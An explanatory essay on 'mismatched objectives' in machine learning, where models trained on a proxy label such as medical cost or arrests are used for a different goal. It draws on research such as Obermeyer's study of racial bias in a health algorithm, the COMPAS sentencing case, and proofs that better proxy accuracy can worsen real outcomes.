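# Mismatched objectives: models trained for one target and used for another, and what explanations reveal

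## What are mismatched objectives?

An engineer has a model that predicts which engines will fail and uses it to get ideas for building a better engine. The model may predict failures very well but still be a poor guide to design, because nobody trained it for that. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives a version of this example under the name "mismatched objectives".

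Every model of this kind has a training target, which is the quantity its developers trained it to predict or optimise, as recorded in the data. Here the target is whether an engine broke down. Operators are the engineers, clinicians or managers who decide how to use a model's output, and their deployment goal is whatever they want to achieve with it. The engineer wants an engine that breaks down less often, and probably one that also burns less fuel and costs less to make. Objectives are mismatched when the target and the goal differ in a way that can change decisions. Some differences don't change decisions. Suppose a workshop can inspect ten engines a month and picks them by predicted repair cost, although its goal is to reduce time out of service. If repair cost and time out of service put the engines in the same order, the workshop inspects the same ten either way and the difference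 does no harm.

### How a model learns, and how developers score it

Most predictive models learn from labelled examples. Each example pairs features, the model's inputs, such as an engine's age or vibration reading, with a label, the recorded answer. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of predicting the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. Counting the males and females at each number of rings and predicting the more common sex gives a rule of male for up to eight rings and female for nine or more. This rule makes many mistakes because the counts are mostly close, but no other rule based only on rings makes fewer.

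With hundreds of features nobody can count their way to a rule, so developers turn the task into an optimisation problem. They choose a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each prediction according to how badly it misses the label, and a training procedure searches a family of possible models for one with a low average penalty over the n examples:

average loss = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the features of example i, f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction and yᵢ is the label. In this basic set-up, the formula reflects people's goals only through the label. If the label records whether the engine failed within 30 days, the sum has no term for fuel consumption or manufacturing cost, however much the engineer cares about them.

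A model could reach a low average loss by memorising its training examples. Developers therefore hold out part of the data as a test set and score the finished model on it. A good test score is evidence that performance carries over to new cases from the same source. Hardt and Recht describe this kind of success as doing "more of the same".

The usual scores are accuracy, AUC and calibration. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) calculates all of them for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. The data covered 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

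Accuracy is the share of cases that a model classifies correctly, and it requires a cut-off. With a risk of 10% or more counted as high, ADNEX classified 578 women as high-risk, 414 of them correctly, and 316 as low-risk, 296 of them correctly, for an accuracy of 0.79. Accuracy weights each of the 20 missed cancers the same as each of the 164 false alarms, although a surgeon who adopts a 10% cut-off accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every malignant tumour operated on.

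AUC needs no cut-off. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour a higher probability of malignancy than a randomly chosen woman with a benign tumour. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX scored 0.91.

ADNEX did less well on calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The women had 23% more cancers than its probabilities added up to. The model therefore ranked patients well but understated their risk, an error that doesn't affect AUC because AUC depends only on rank. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, yet surgeons who followed the new numbers would withhold advanced surgery even from women at extremely high risk. They also warn that good ranking and good calibration together do not justify using a model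 for decisions, since neither accounts for the consequences of errors.

### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is a human-readable account of what a model relies on, either for one prediction or for the model as a whole. This definition is loose, as is the field's. Doshi-Velez and Kim call a system interpretable if it can explain itself in terms a person understands, and they concede that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates transparency, where a person can follow how the model works, from post-hoc explanations, which people extract from a trained model without necessarily learning how it works. Examples of post-hoc explanations include a list of similar past cases and a heat map over an image.

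The most common form of explanation for models that work on tables of data is feature attribution, which gives each feature a share of the credit for a prediction. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of failure for one engine, and the fleet average is 10%. An attribution might credit 12 of the extra 20 points to vibration, 5 to age and 3 to oil temperature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, caution that most attributions are associational, meaning they describe how the prediction depends on the features relative to a chosen baseline. Interpreting them as causes requires further assumptions, which researchers rarely state and which hold even less often.

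What an explanation is useful for also depends on whether it covers one case or the whole model. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that explaining a single decision suits someone who needs to justify it, such as the rejection of a loan, while explaining general patterns may matter more for scientific understanding or detecting bias. General patterns are also likely to be more useful to an engineer looking for design ideas.

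### The argument from incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations from a model that already performs well because they have formalised the problem incompletely. Formalising a problem means turning what people want into something a computer can optimise and a test can score. If part of what they want is left out, neither the training procedure nor the test can take it into account.

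Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position that combines several sensors is uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain. Similarly, the predictions of a model trained on a small data set would vary if developers trained it on other samples, and statisticians can estimate that variation. Incompleteness produces what Doshi-Velez and Kim call "unquantified bias", an error in a consistent direction whose size nobody has measured. More data can reduce uncertainty without removing incompleteness. For example, another million engine records with the same failure label would make predictions of failure more precise, but the loss would still omit the designer's goal.

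They list five situations of this kind. In science, the goal is knowledge, which nobody can fully define. In complex tasks where safety is at stake, nobody can list every circumstance in which a system might fail. A notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode. Two well-defined aims, such as privacy and prediction quality, may compete in ways that people have to settle case by case. The fifth is mismatched objectives, in which the algorithm optimises an incomplete version of the ultimate goal, such as a proxy (a measurable quantity used in place of one that is hard to measure).

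Doshi-Velez and Kim give two examples of this last situation. A clinical system might optimise cholesterol control without considering how likely patients are to keep to the treatment, so it could favour a drug that works best in those who take it but that many patients give up. In the second example, an automotive engineer is interested in engine data to build a better car, not to predict failures. They report no data and name no clinic or manufacturer where this went wrong, so these one-line examples explain the term but are not evidence of how often the problem occurs or how much damage it does.

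They acknowledge that some systems need no explanation, either because unacceptable results have no significant consequences or because the problem has been studied well enough, and the system validated enough in real applications, for people to trust it even though it is imperfect. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. But the exemption for well-validated systems covers only the use in which they were validated. Ten years of good results in maintenance, for example, do not validate a failure predictor for design work.

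Their claim for explanations is also modest: explanations are one way among others to make the effects of such gaps visible, and they may not always expose a gap, let alone close it. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, offers another way, a statistical test. The user names a quantity that the model should not be predicting, then compares how well the model predicts it with how well the model predicts an acceptable outcome. For a tool that diagnoses depression, the unwanted quantity might be chronic pain, which can accompany depression and may need different treatment. If the tool predicts pain as well as it predicts depression, the claim that it detects depression is in doubt. In an admissions example, Coston could establish that the model predicted the intended outcome better than it predicted gender, but could not establish the same for race. Failing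 the test is inconclusive, because a sound model can also fail. The test also works only for unwanted quantities that someone has thought of in advance, whereas an explanation can reveal a feature that nobody suspected.

Lipton had reached a similar position by considering how models are evaluated. Common metrics use only the model's predictions and the true labels. Lipton infers that people who ask for an interpretation as well as a good score want something the score leaves out, and concludes that the demand for interpretability arises when test performance doesn't match the real-world consequences of using a model. For instance, a hiring algorithm should be ethical and legal as well as serve productivity, but developers typically cannot optimise ethics or legality directly. In medical research, the goal may be to find causes, but a model can minimise its error through correlation alone.

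A request for an explanation is at best a hint of a mismatch, because, as Lipton allows, a person might simply feel more at ease with a model they understand, even if the understanding serves no purpose. Explanation is also not always the best remedy. For some problems, Lipton expects richer loss functions and performance metrics to narrow the mismatch directly. When an objective is easy to repair, repairing it seems better than relying on explanations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues for interpretation in the harder case, where evaluators have not decided exactly what a test should measure. Trustworthy interpretation can then help them find out whether good scores across tasks reflect a general capability or a set of shortcuts.

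### The gap in terms of measurement, and what it is not

Later researchers have restated the gap as a measurement problem. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) study systematic differences between Y*, the outcome that decision-makers care about, and Y, the proxy in the records. For example, Y* might be medical need and Y the cost of care, or Y* might be job performance and Y a supervisor's reviews. Developers compute held-out scores against Y, so a strong score does not establish that a model predicts Y*. Guerdan and colleagues also describe the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment from Chouldechova and colleagues in which one imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what concerns remain. Poor prediction cannot be the cause of those concerns. The engineer would still have many, because knowing exactly which engines will fail does not show how to design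 a better one.

Terms for mismatched objectives vary by field. Guerdan and colleagues use "target variable bias". *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses "proxy-construct mismatch", as when graduation stands in for academic success or hospital readmission for quality of care. For industrial systems, *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (2026) lists "proxy mismatch" alongside objectives that omit relevant constraints and objectives that ignore deployment conditions.

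People easily confuse mismatched objectives with noisy labels and distribution shift. Noisy labels are random recording errors, such as mechanics occasionally ticking the wrong box. These errors tend to average out over many engines, while a mismatch pushes predictions in the same direction every time. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) notes that researchers often assume proxy labels differ from true ones only by random noise, despite evidence of a non-random relationship between, for example, arrests and actual offending. Distribution shift is a change in the data after deployment, such as when a new fuel comes into use. It can ruin a failure predictor even if its target was exactly what its users wanted, whereas a mismatch is present from the first day.

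A model may also learn something other than its training target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old location. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can happen even when developers specify the right goal and give correct feedback throughout training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) attributes it to training data that fit several goals, which lead to different behavior only in new situations. With mismatched objectives, by contrast, the model may have learned its target perfectly, but the target is wrong for how the model is used.

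## In what ways does a model's target differ from the goal it is used for?

Some mismatches exist from the start because developers train a model on a target that differs from what its intended users want. Others arise later, when someone uses a model that suits its original purpose for a different one. For example, a model that predicts failures may meet a maintenance crew's needs, with a mismatch arising only when an engineer uses it to guide design. The timing affects who can fix the problem. Developers can correct a poorly chosen target by retraining the model, but they may never learn that someone is using a finished model for a new purpose.

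### The target is a proxy

Developers can train a model to predict only what their data record, and the data often leave out what users care about. For example, a hospital database records how much each patient cost but not how much care each patient will need next year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied the consequences of using predicted cost in place of health need. Health systems across the United States used a commercial algorithm to find patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer people with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients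 for enrolment if their predicted costs were above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctor, who considered whether the programme would help them.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They linked the scores to insurance costs and to health records, including diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure. Their test for bias compares Black and white patients who received the same score:

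E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Here R is the risk score, Y is an outcome and E is the average. If the two sides are equal, a given score means the same thing for both groups, at least for that outcome.

Black and white patients with the same algorithm score had roughly the same costs, but the Black patients were in worse health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

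Both results are possible because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. All of the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues cite other barriers from earlier research, such as transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicts cost accurately must therefore understate Black patients' needs.

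To estimate how much this affected selection, the researchers ran a simulation. They compared a white patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, gave the place to the Black patient if that patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% comes from this procedure, not from a working model. The procedure also never replaced a white patient with a sicker white patient, so it measures the disparity and does not forecast who would enrol if the programme took the sickest patients.

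Changing the label had a smaller effect, though still a large one. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, without race as an input, that differed only in their training target. In the table, "avoidable cost" means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. Each row describes the patients one model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
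|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, but none did badly on the others. The choice of label nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group, although someone who saw only the two middle columns might regard it as a technical detail.

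The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and found the same problem. Black patients had, in total, 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to replace the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the features and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The study did not test whether the new scores made patients healthier.

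Human review did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. If the programme had picked the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands, 26.9% would have been Black.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the mismatch by comparing the scores with a second outcome, without needing an explanation of how the model arrived at them. They needed health records for the comparison, and it helped that they knew what the label was, since a buyer might hear only that the product predicts "risk". An explanation might not have aroused suspicion, because past costs and diagnoses are what one would expect to find in a model of medical need.

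Mullainathan (2021), who co-wrote the study, suggested in a talk that developers choose such labels partly because people often use "utilization" and "health" as synonyms. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021), Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue more generally that algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and extend it to more people, and that this source of bias is harder to detect than others.

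In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) give more examples from their work with hospitals, insurers and government agencies. A clinic wants to predict which patients will choose to skip an appointment, but it trains its model on all missed appointments, including those of people who had no way to get there. A model meant to predict the onset of heart failure is trained on billing codes, which depend on whether a doctor noticed the disease and how the hospital bills for it. A standard emergency triage tool is meant to find people who need immediate attention, but it estimates, among other things, how many resources a patient will use.

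They rate the risk of bias in each of these examples as high, but most of the ratings are hypotheses that still need checking. For triage, they worked with one medical centre to check. They asked emergency doctors and nurses which conditions they would least want to miss, looked for those conditions in the records, and found that the existing tool caught them much better in white patients than in Black patients. They also report that poorly chosen targets are far more common than models that have the right target but predict it badly for some groups. That comparison comes from their work with organisations that called them in to look for bias, so it may not hold for predictive models in general.

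A proxy for health can also favour people who use a lot of health care, whatever their race. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model whose significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. None of these is relevant to strokes, but all are signs that a person sees doctors often.

### The target leaves out part of the goal

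A training target can accurately measure one part of the goal and omit the rest. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without considering adherence (whether patients keep taking the drug). Omitting adherence can reverse a decision.

Suppose drug A lowers cholesterol by 50% in patients who take it and drug B lowers it by 35%. After a year, half of the patients who received a prescription for A are still taking it, compared with 80% for B. If those who stop get no benefit, the average reductions across everyone with a prescription are:

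Drug A: 0.50 × 50% = 25%

Drug B: 0.80 × 35% = 28%

A model trained only on patients who completed the treatment would recommend A, but a clinic that wants to lower cholesterol across all its patients should prefer B.

The omission matters only when fewer than 56% of patients keep taking drug A. Above that level drug A is the better choice, because 0.56 × 50% is 28%. Drug A is also better for a patient who is 90% likely to continue with either drug, with an expected reduction of 45% against 31.5%. The clinic therefore cannot correct the model by always choosing its second recommendation. The clinic needs information about adherence, or a label that already reflects it, such as the cholesterol level after a year of everyone who was prescribed the drug, including those who stopped.

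Even that label might not cover the whole goal, and one model can have several mismatches at once. Doctors lower cholesterol mainly to prevent heart attacks and strokes, so cholesterol is a proxy too. Patients also care about side effects.

*AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes an algorithm that predicted how long patients would stay in hospital. The hospital planned to send case managers, who help arrange discharge, to patients with short predicted stays so that it could treat more people. The algorithm learned that patients from less affluent zip codes tended to stay longer, so the plan would have directed help away from them. The predictions may well have been correct, but the target covered only how quickly patients left, and a hospital presumably also wants to help patients whose circumstances make it hard to go home. The hospital abandoned the algorithm before deployment, so the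 case is evidence only that such a design can get a long way through development.

### The target is what happened, and the goal is what would happen under equal care

Even a complete, error-free label that measures the right quantity records what happened to people under the care they actually received. Doctors often want to know what would happen if everyone received the same care. This is a counterfactual outcome, the result for the same case under a different action. In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Tal (2023) uses the term "target specification bias" for the error that arises when the variable that the labels record does not match the variable as decision-makers define it.

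One of Tal's examples is a screening tool for skin cancer. Developers take the labels from pathologists, who examine biopsy tissue and decide whether it is cancerous, and they count the tool as accurate if it reproduces their verdicts. In the United States, doctors typically diagnose Black patients at a later stage of the disease, so the data may contain few samples of early cancer from Black patients. A dermatologist wants to know whether her patient's lesion is cancer. In Tal's terms, she wants to predict the diagnosis that the patient would receive if diagnostic practice were equally reliable for Black and white patients, but the labels come from actual practice, where reliability differs between the two groups.

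Even if every biopsy result were correct and correctly recorded, the data would still lack the early cancers that no doctor sent for biopsy. More data from the same hospitals would not help, because the same referral habits would produce them. Tal's evidence for the example is thin, however. The study he cites for the shortage of early samples concerns one rare cancer, mycosis fungoides. He also does not measure the effect on any screening tool, so the example shows that the problem can exist but not how large it is.

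The same reasoning applies to predictions of how patients will fare, where simple arithmetic makes the problem easier to see. A model trained on outcomes learns the risk for patients with features x, averaged over the treatments t that such patients received:

P(death | x) = Σ P(death | x, t) × P(t | x)

The sum runs over all treatments. The last term, P(t | x), is how often the hospital gives treatment t to patients with features x. In an invented example, two groups of patients are equally ill. In both, 5% die with intensive treatment and 15% with ordinary treatment. If the hospital treats 80% of the first group intensively but only 20% of the second, the death rates are 7% and 13%. A perfect model of the records will predict nearly twice the risk for the second group, although the groups would have the same risk under equal treatment.

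Unequal treatment of this kind is not always unjust. Tal also discusses a pneumonia model that learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death because doctors had treated asthma patients more aggressively. The doctors had acted correctly, and an experiment to remove the distortion from the data would have meant withholding good care.

Tal distinguishes his category from proxies such as cost, which is a different kind of property from illness. Developers can often reduce that mismatch by choosing a label closer to illness. Counterfactual deaths are the same kind of property as actual deaths, but no hospital can record them. Developers have to infer them, using assumptions about how the care in the records differs from the care they want to hold constant.

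Tal draws here on metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom that no outside influence disturbs, a condition that no laboratory can achieve. Scientists therefore do not treat even the best atomic clock as perfectly accurate. They study how its conditions depart from the ideal, estimate the effect on its rate and include the remaining uncertainty when they report its accuracy. Tal wants developers of medical models to do the same by reporting accuracy relative to the counterfactual target, with a margin for what they do not know. He acknowledges that methods for this are still at an early stage in machine learning.

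Even with better methods, someone would still have to decide what "equal care" means. Hospitals often lack an agreed definition of the kind a clock-maker works towards. Tal notes that it would make little sense to allocate resources to children with asthma according to the diagnosis they would have received as adults. Patients, doctors and insurers may also disagree about which differences to set aside.

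### A score moves to a new use

In the cases so far, the mismatch was present in the design, but reuse can also create one, as in the criminal case of Eric Loomis. The company Northpointe designed the COMPAS tool to help corrections departments decide where to place offenders, how to manage them and what treatment to plan. It uses a person's criminal file and an interview to rate the risk of reoffending on scales from one to ten. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), only probation and parole departments used such tools at first, and courts later adopted them for sentencing.

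Prosecutors contended that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales, and a warning against using the scores to decide whether to send someone to prison or how harsh a sentence should be. The judge nevertheless cited the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when he ruled out probation. He imposed consecutive sentences of four and seven years, with six of those years in confinement.

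A reoffending score predicts one outcome, while a sentencing decision has several purposes. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that only some of these purposes have to do with reducing reoffending. The score does not measure how serious a crime was, for example. Even when the purpose is to reduce reoffending, a high score does not show that prison would achieve it. The score is much more relevant to a parole officer deciding whom to supervise most closely.

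But the two uses overlap. A judge considering probation has to ask whether the offender can live safely in the community, and the likelihood of another crime is clearly relevant to that. The court allowed sentencing judges to consider the scores within limits. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that other independent factors supported it and that the score had not been decisive. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported that the court also required the scores to come with warnings about the tool's limitations. Loomis's own report had carried a warning, but the judge still included the score in the reasons for the sentence.

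The score may or may not have changed the sentence. The judge later said that he had used it to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. If so, the mismatch did no harm in this case. But people can't easily know how they would have decided without information they had already seen. The score was also weaker corroboration than it may have seemed, because COMPAS had drawn on the same criminal history that the judge cited separately.

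Lenders use credit scores to predict whether a borrower will fall behind on payments. In the United States, many insurers now also use credit records to set premiums for cars and homes, and some employers check the credit reports of job applicants. Insurers generally use separate scores trained on insurance losses, so they have reused the features but replaced the target. But an employer who reads a credit report as a sign of honesty or diligence usually has no comparable evidence that it predicts either.

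American law permits both practices within limits. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act lets insurers use credit reports for underwriting and lets employers obtain them with the applicant's written permission. Some states are stricter. California, for example, bars car insurers from basing premiums on credit history and limits employers' credit checks to certain kinds of job. Legal permission does not show that a score suits its new use, and the ruling in Loomis's case did not show this for COMPAS either.

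### When a proxy is good enough

One might object that nearly every model relies on a proxy and that many of them work well. Tal agrees that some discrepancies are negligible. Kitchen scales do not measure mass as physicists define it, but this doesn't matter for cooking because what they measure has a stable and well-understood relationship to mass. He also accepts that matching the labels may be enough for low-stakes decisions, such as which products to recommend to shoppers.

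Even the cost label could be reasonably defended. Sicker people cost more to treat on average, insurance claims record costs well, and the care programmes were partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms of this type by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues consider this source of bias so dangerous because cost seemed an effective choice by the usual measures.

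A proxy is adequate if it leads to much the same choices at the cut-off as the goal itself would. The workshop that can inspect only ten engines a month, for example, needs a proxy that picks mostly the same ten. High correlation with the goal does not guarantee this. In the study, predictions of cost and of chronic illness correlated highly but selected different people. A proxy can be wrong by a constant amount or proportion and still rank everyone correctly, but it can misrank them when its relationship to the goal varies among the people or machines being compared, as the relationship between cost and illness varied by race. Operators can check for this if they have a better measure of the goal for at least a sample of cases. Otherwise they are assuming that the proxy is adequate, which may be acceptable when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

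Whether a proxy is good also depends on what the model is used for. A health system could use the original algorithm to forecast next year's spending without changing its label, because cost is then the goal.

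## Why does accuracy not reveal the difference?

Developers test a model against the same kind of label they trained it on. If they trained it to predict next year's medical costs, they also test it on medical costs, so a good score shows only that it predicts costs well.

Accuracy, AUC and calibration, like the training loss, depend only on predictions and labels, so they stay the same when the deployment goal changes. A failure predictor with an AUC of 0.90 keeps that score whether a maintenance crew uses it to schedule inspections or an engineer hopes to use it to redesign the engine.

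Benefit fraud is hard to label because it depends on what the claimant intended. According to Coston, the UK Department for Work and Pensions therefore used a proxy label that marked any claim containing an inaccuracy, even an honest mistake. Suppose a model flags 1,000 claims and 900 of them contain an inaccuracy. By this label, the model is right about 90% of the claims it flags, whether 800 of them are fraudulent or only 80.

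In the law school example, Coston trained a simple model on admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict which students would get above-median grades in their first year. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.22 with first-year grades and 0.39 with race. Coston warns against reading too much into raw correlations, which can partly reflect how common each outcome is (93% of the students in the data were white). But an admissions office that tested the model only on grades wouldn't see the correlation with race, so it couldn't investigate it.

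### When a better score makes the model worse

Michael Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel prove in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that improving a model's predictions of the proxy can worsen its predictions of the real outcome. They argue against the "kitchen sink" approach, in which developers give a model every available feature because they expect it to use the informative ones and ignore the rest.

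As before, Y* is the outcome that people care about and Y is the proxy in the records. Let X be the features already in the model and Z a feature that developers might add. Let f(X) be the best prediction of the proxy from X alone, and f(X, Z) the best prediction from both. Theorem 1 compares the two models' mean squared errors on the real outcome, meaning the average squared gap between the prediction and Y*. Slightly rearranged, it is:

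error with Z − error without Z = E[Var(f(X, Z) | X)] − 2 × E[Cov(f(X, Z), Y* | X)]

E is an average, and "| X" means "among cases with the same X". The first term is the variance that Z adds to the predictions for cases with the same X. It is never negative, so it cannot reduce the error. The second term contains a covariance, which is positive if the new predictions tend to be higher where the real outcome is higher, and negative if they tend to be lower there. If the covariance is negative, both terms increase the error, so the model is more accurate without Z.

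Corollary 1 turns this into a rule about signs for models in which Z simply adds a fixed amount per unit to the prediction. Developers should drop Z if, given the other features, it correlates with the proxy in one direction and with the real outcome in the other:

sign of E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] = − sign of E[Cov(Y*, Z | X)]

They should also drop it if it predicts the proxy but, given X, has no correlation with the real outcome. This rule doesn't catch every harmful feature. By the equation above, Z improves the model only if the covariance between the new predictions and Y* is more than half of the first term, so a feature that is weakly correlated with the real outcome in the right direction can still make the model worse.

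Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the rule with courts, which want to know whether an arrested person will commit another crime but have records only of arrests. In their artificial population, arrests depend both on what people do and on how heavily the police patrol their neighbourhood:

behaviour = β × policing + personal tendency

arrests = α × policing + γ × behaviour + chance

The equations apply to an earlier and a later period, and δ measures how much a person's tendency persists between them. The main quantities each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A simple model predicts later arrests from earlier arrests, and a complex one also uses the neighbourhood.

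The researchers set α, γ and δ to 0.4 and varied β, the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour. When β is zero, people behave no differently in heavily policed areas, and the equations imply the following mean squared errors.

| Prediction based on | Error on later arrests (proxy) | Error on later behaviour (real outcome) |
|---|---|---|
| The average for everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earlier arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
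| Earlier arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

The complex model, which adds the neighbourhood, predicts behaviour worse than the simple one, and worse than assuming that everyone is average. But if the developers can see only the middle column, adding the neighbourhood looks like a clear improvement.

Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. Police there catch a larger share of offences, so that person has probably committed fewer and is likely to commit fewer in future. But they are more likely to be arrested again, because the police are still there. Among people with equal records, policing has a covariance of +0.31 with later arrests and −αγδ, or −0.064, with later behaviour. A model trained on arrests therefore raises its prediction for people in heavily policed areas, even though they are less likely to offend than others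 with the same record.

This depends on neighbourhood having little effect on behaviour. With the other settings unchanged, the complex model predicts behaviour better once β exceeds about 0.38. The signs differ only up to a β of about 0.09, so between these two values, using neighbourhood does harm, but the rule would not lead developers to drop it.

Nobody can estimate β from arrest records. In a more realistic test, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Their simple model used age and the number of past arrests, and the complex one added whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The data recorded later arrests but not later offending, which the researchers simulated under a range of assumptions. The simple model had the higher AUC for offending when they assumed that, at equal age and record, people arrested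 in heavily policed districts offend less. The complex model had the higher AUC when they assumed that such people offend sufficiently more. The choice between the models therefore depends on an assumption about crime that neither the data nor an AUC for later arrests can test.

Health data allow a more direct test, because they include a measure closer to need than cost is. The researchers returned to the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, which are synthetic to protect patients' privacy, and trained two models to predict future costs. One used all 150 features. The other used 128, which included current health but not past spending or demographics. They then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The model with 128 features selected more of these high-need patients and more Black patients than the model with 150, however many places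 they assumed the care programme had.

Past spending predicts future spending very well, partly because people with good access to care tend to keep it. Removing it forced the model to rely on illness. This result is stronger evidence than the arrest simulations, although a count of diagnosed diseases also depends on who sees a doctor. The result also shows that a developer who must train on a proxy can sometimes reduce the damage by choosing features carefully. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports related fairness experiments, in which biased labels did more damage in data sets whose features strongly indicated a person's group. Removing such features could reduce the damage. In two data sets where the features were less revealing, even the most biased labels made no significant difference.

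The kitchen-sink approach of including every available feature works when a proxy differs from the real outcome only by independent noise. Suppose a workshop wants to predict an engine's true fuel consumption, Y*, but its gauge gives a reading Y = Y* + S, where S is a random error unrelated to the engine's features. The best prediction of Y is then the best prediction of Y* plus a constant. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that in this case an extra feature cannot increase the error on Y*, provided the model has learned the best prediction its features allow. This guarantee can fail when the error in the label depends on the features, as the gap between arrests and offending depends on policing.

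### When the score improves after deployment

Many organisations keep checking a model's score once it is in use. This can detect some problems, such as a change in the kind of patients a hospital sees. But by then operators are acting on the predictions, and their actions change the outcomes that later serve as labels.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe how a model can harm patients while its AUC rises. In their example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects and experts advise using it less, so the centre decides to reserve it for patients with the longest expected survival. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. It correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing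 tumours die sooner, and the centre stops treating them. Unfortunately, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

The effect on the score is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive for six months. Without it, survival in the fast group falls to 20%. Survival in the slow group stays at 70%, because van Amsterdam and colleagues assume in the formal version of the example that radiotherapy makes no difference to that group's survival.

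| Policy | Survivors, slow group | Survivors, fast group | All survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70 | 40 | 110 | 0.65 |
| Treat only the slow group (the model's policy) | 70 | 20 | 90 | 0.75 |
| Treat only the fast group | 70 | 40 | 110 | 0.65 |

AUC compares every survivor with every patient who died. When the centre treats everyone, 110 survivors and 90 deaths make 9,900 pairs. In 70 × 60 = 4,200 of them, the survivor had a slow tumour and the other patient a fast one, so the model ranked them correctly. In another 4,500, both patients had the same type of tumour, so the pair is a tie and counts as half. The AUC is therefore (4,200 + 2,250) / 9,900, or about 0.65.

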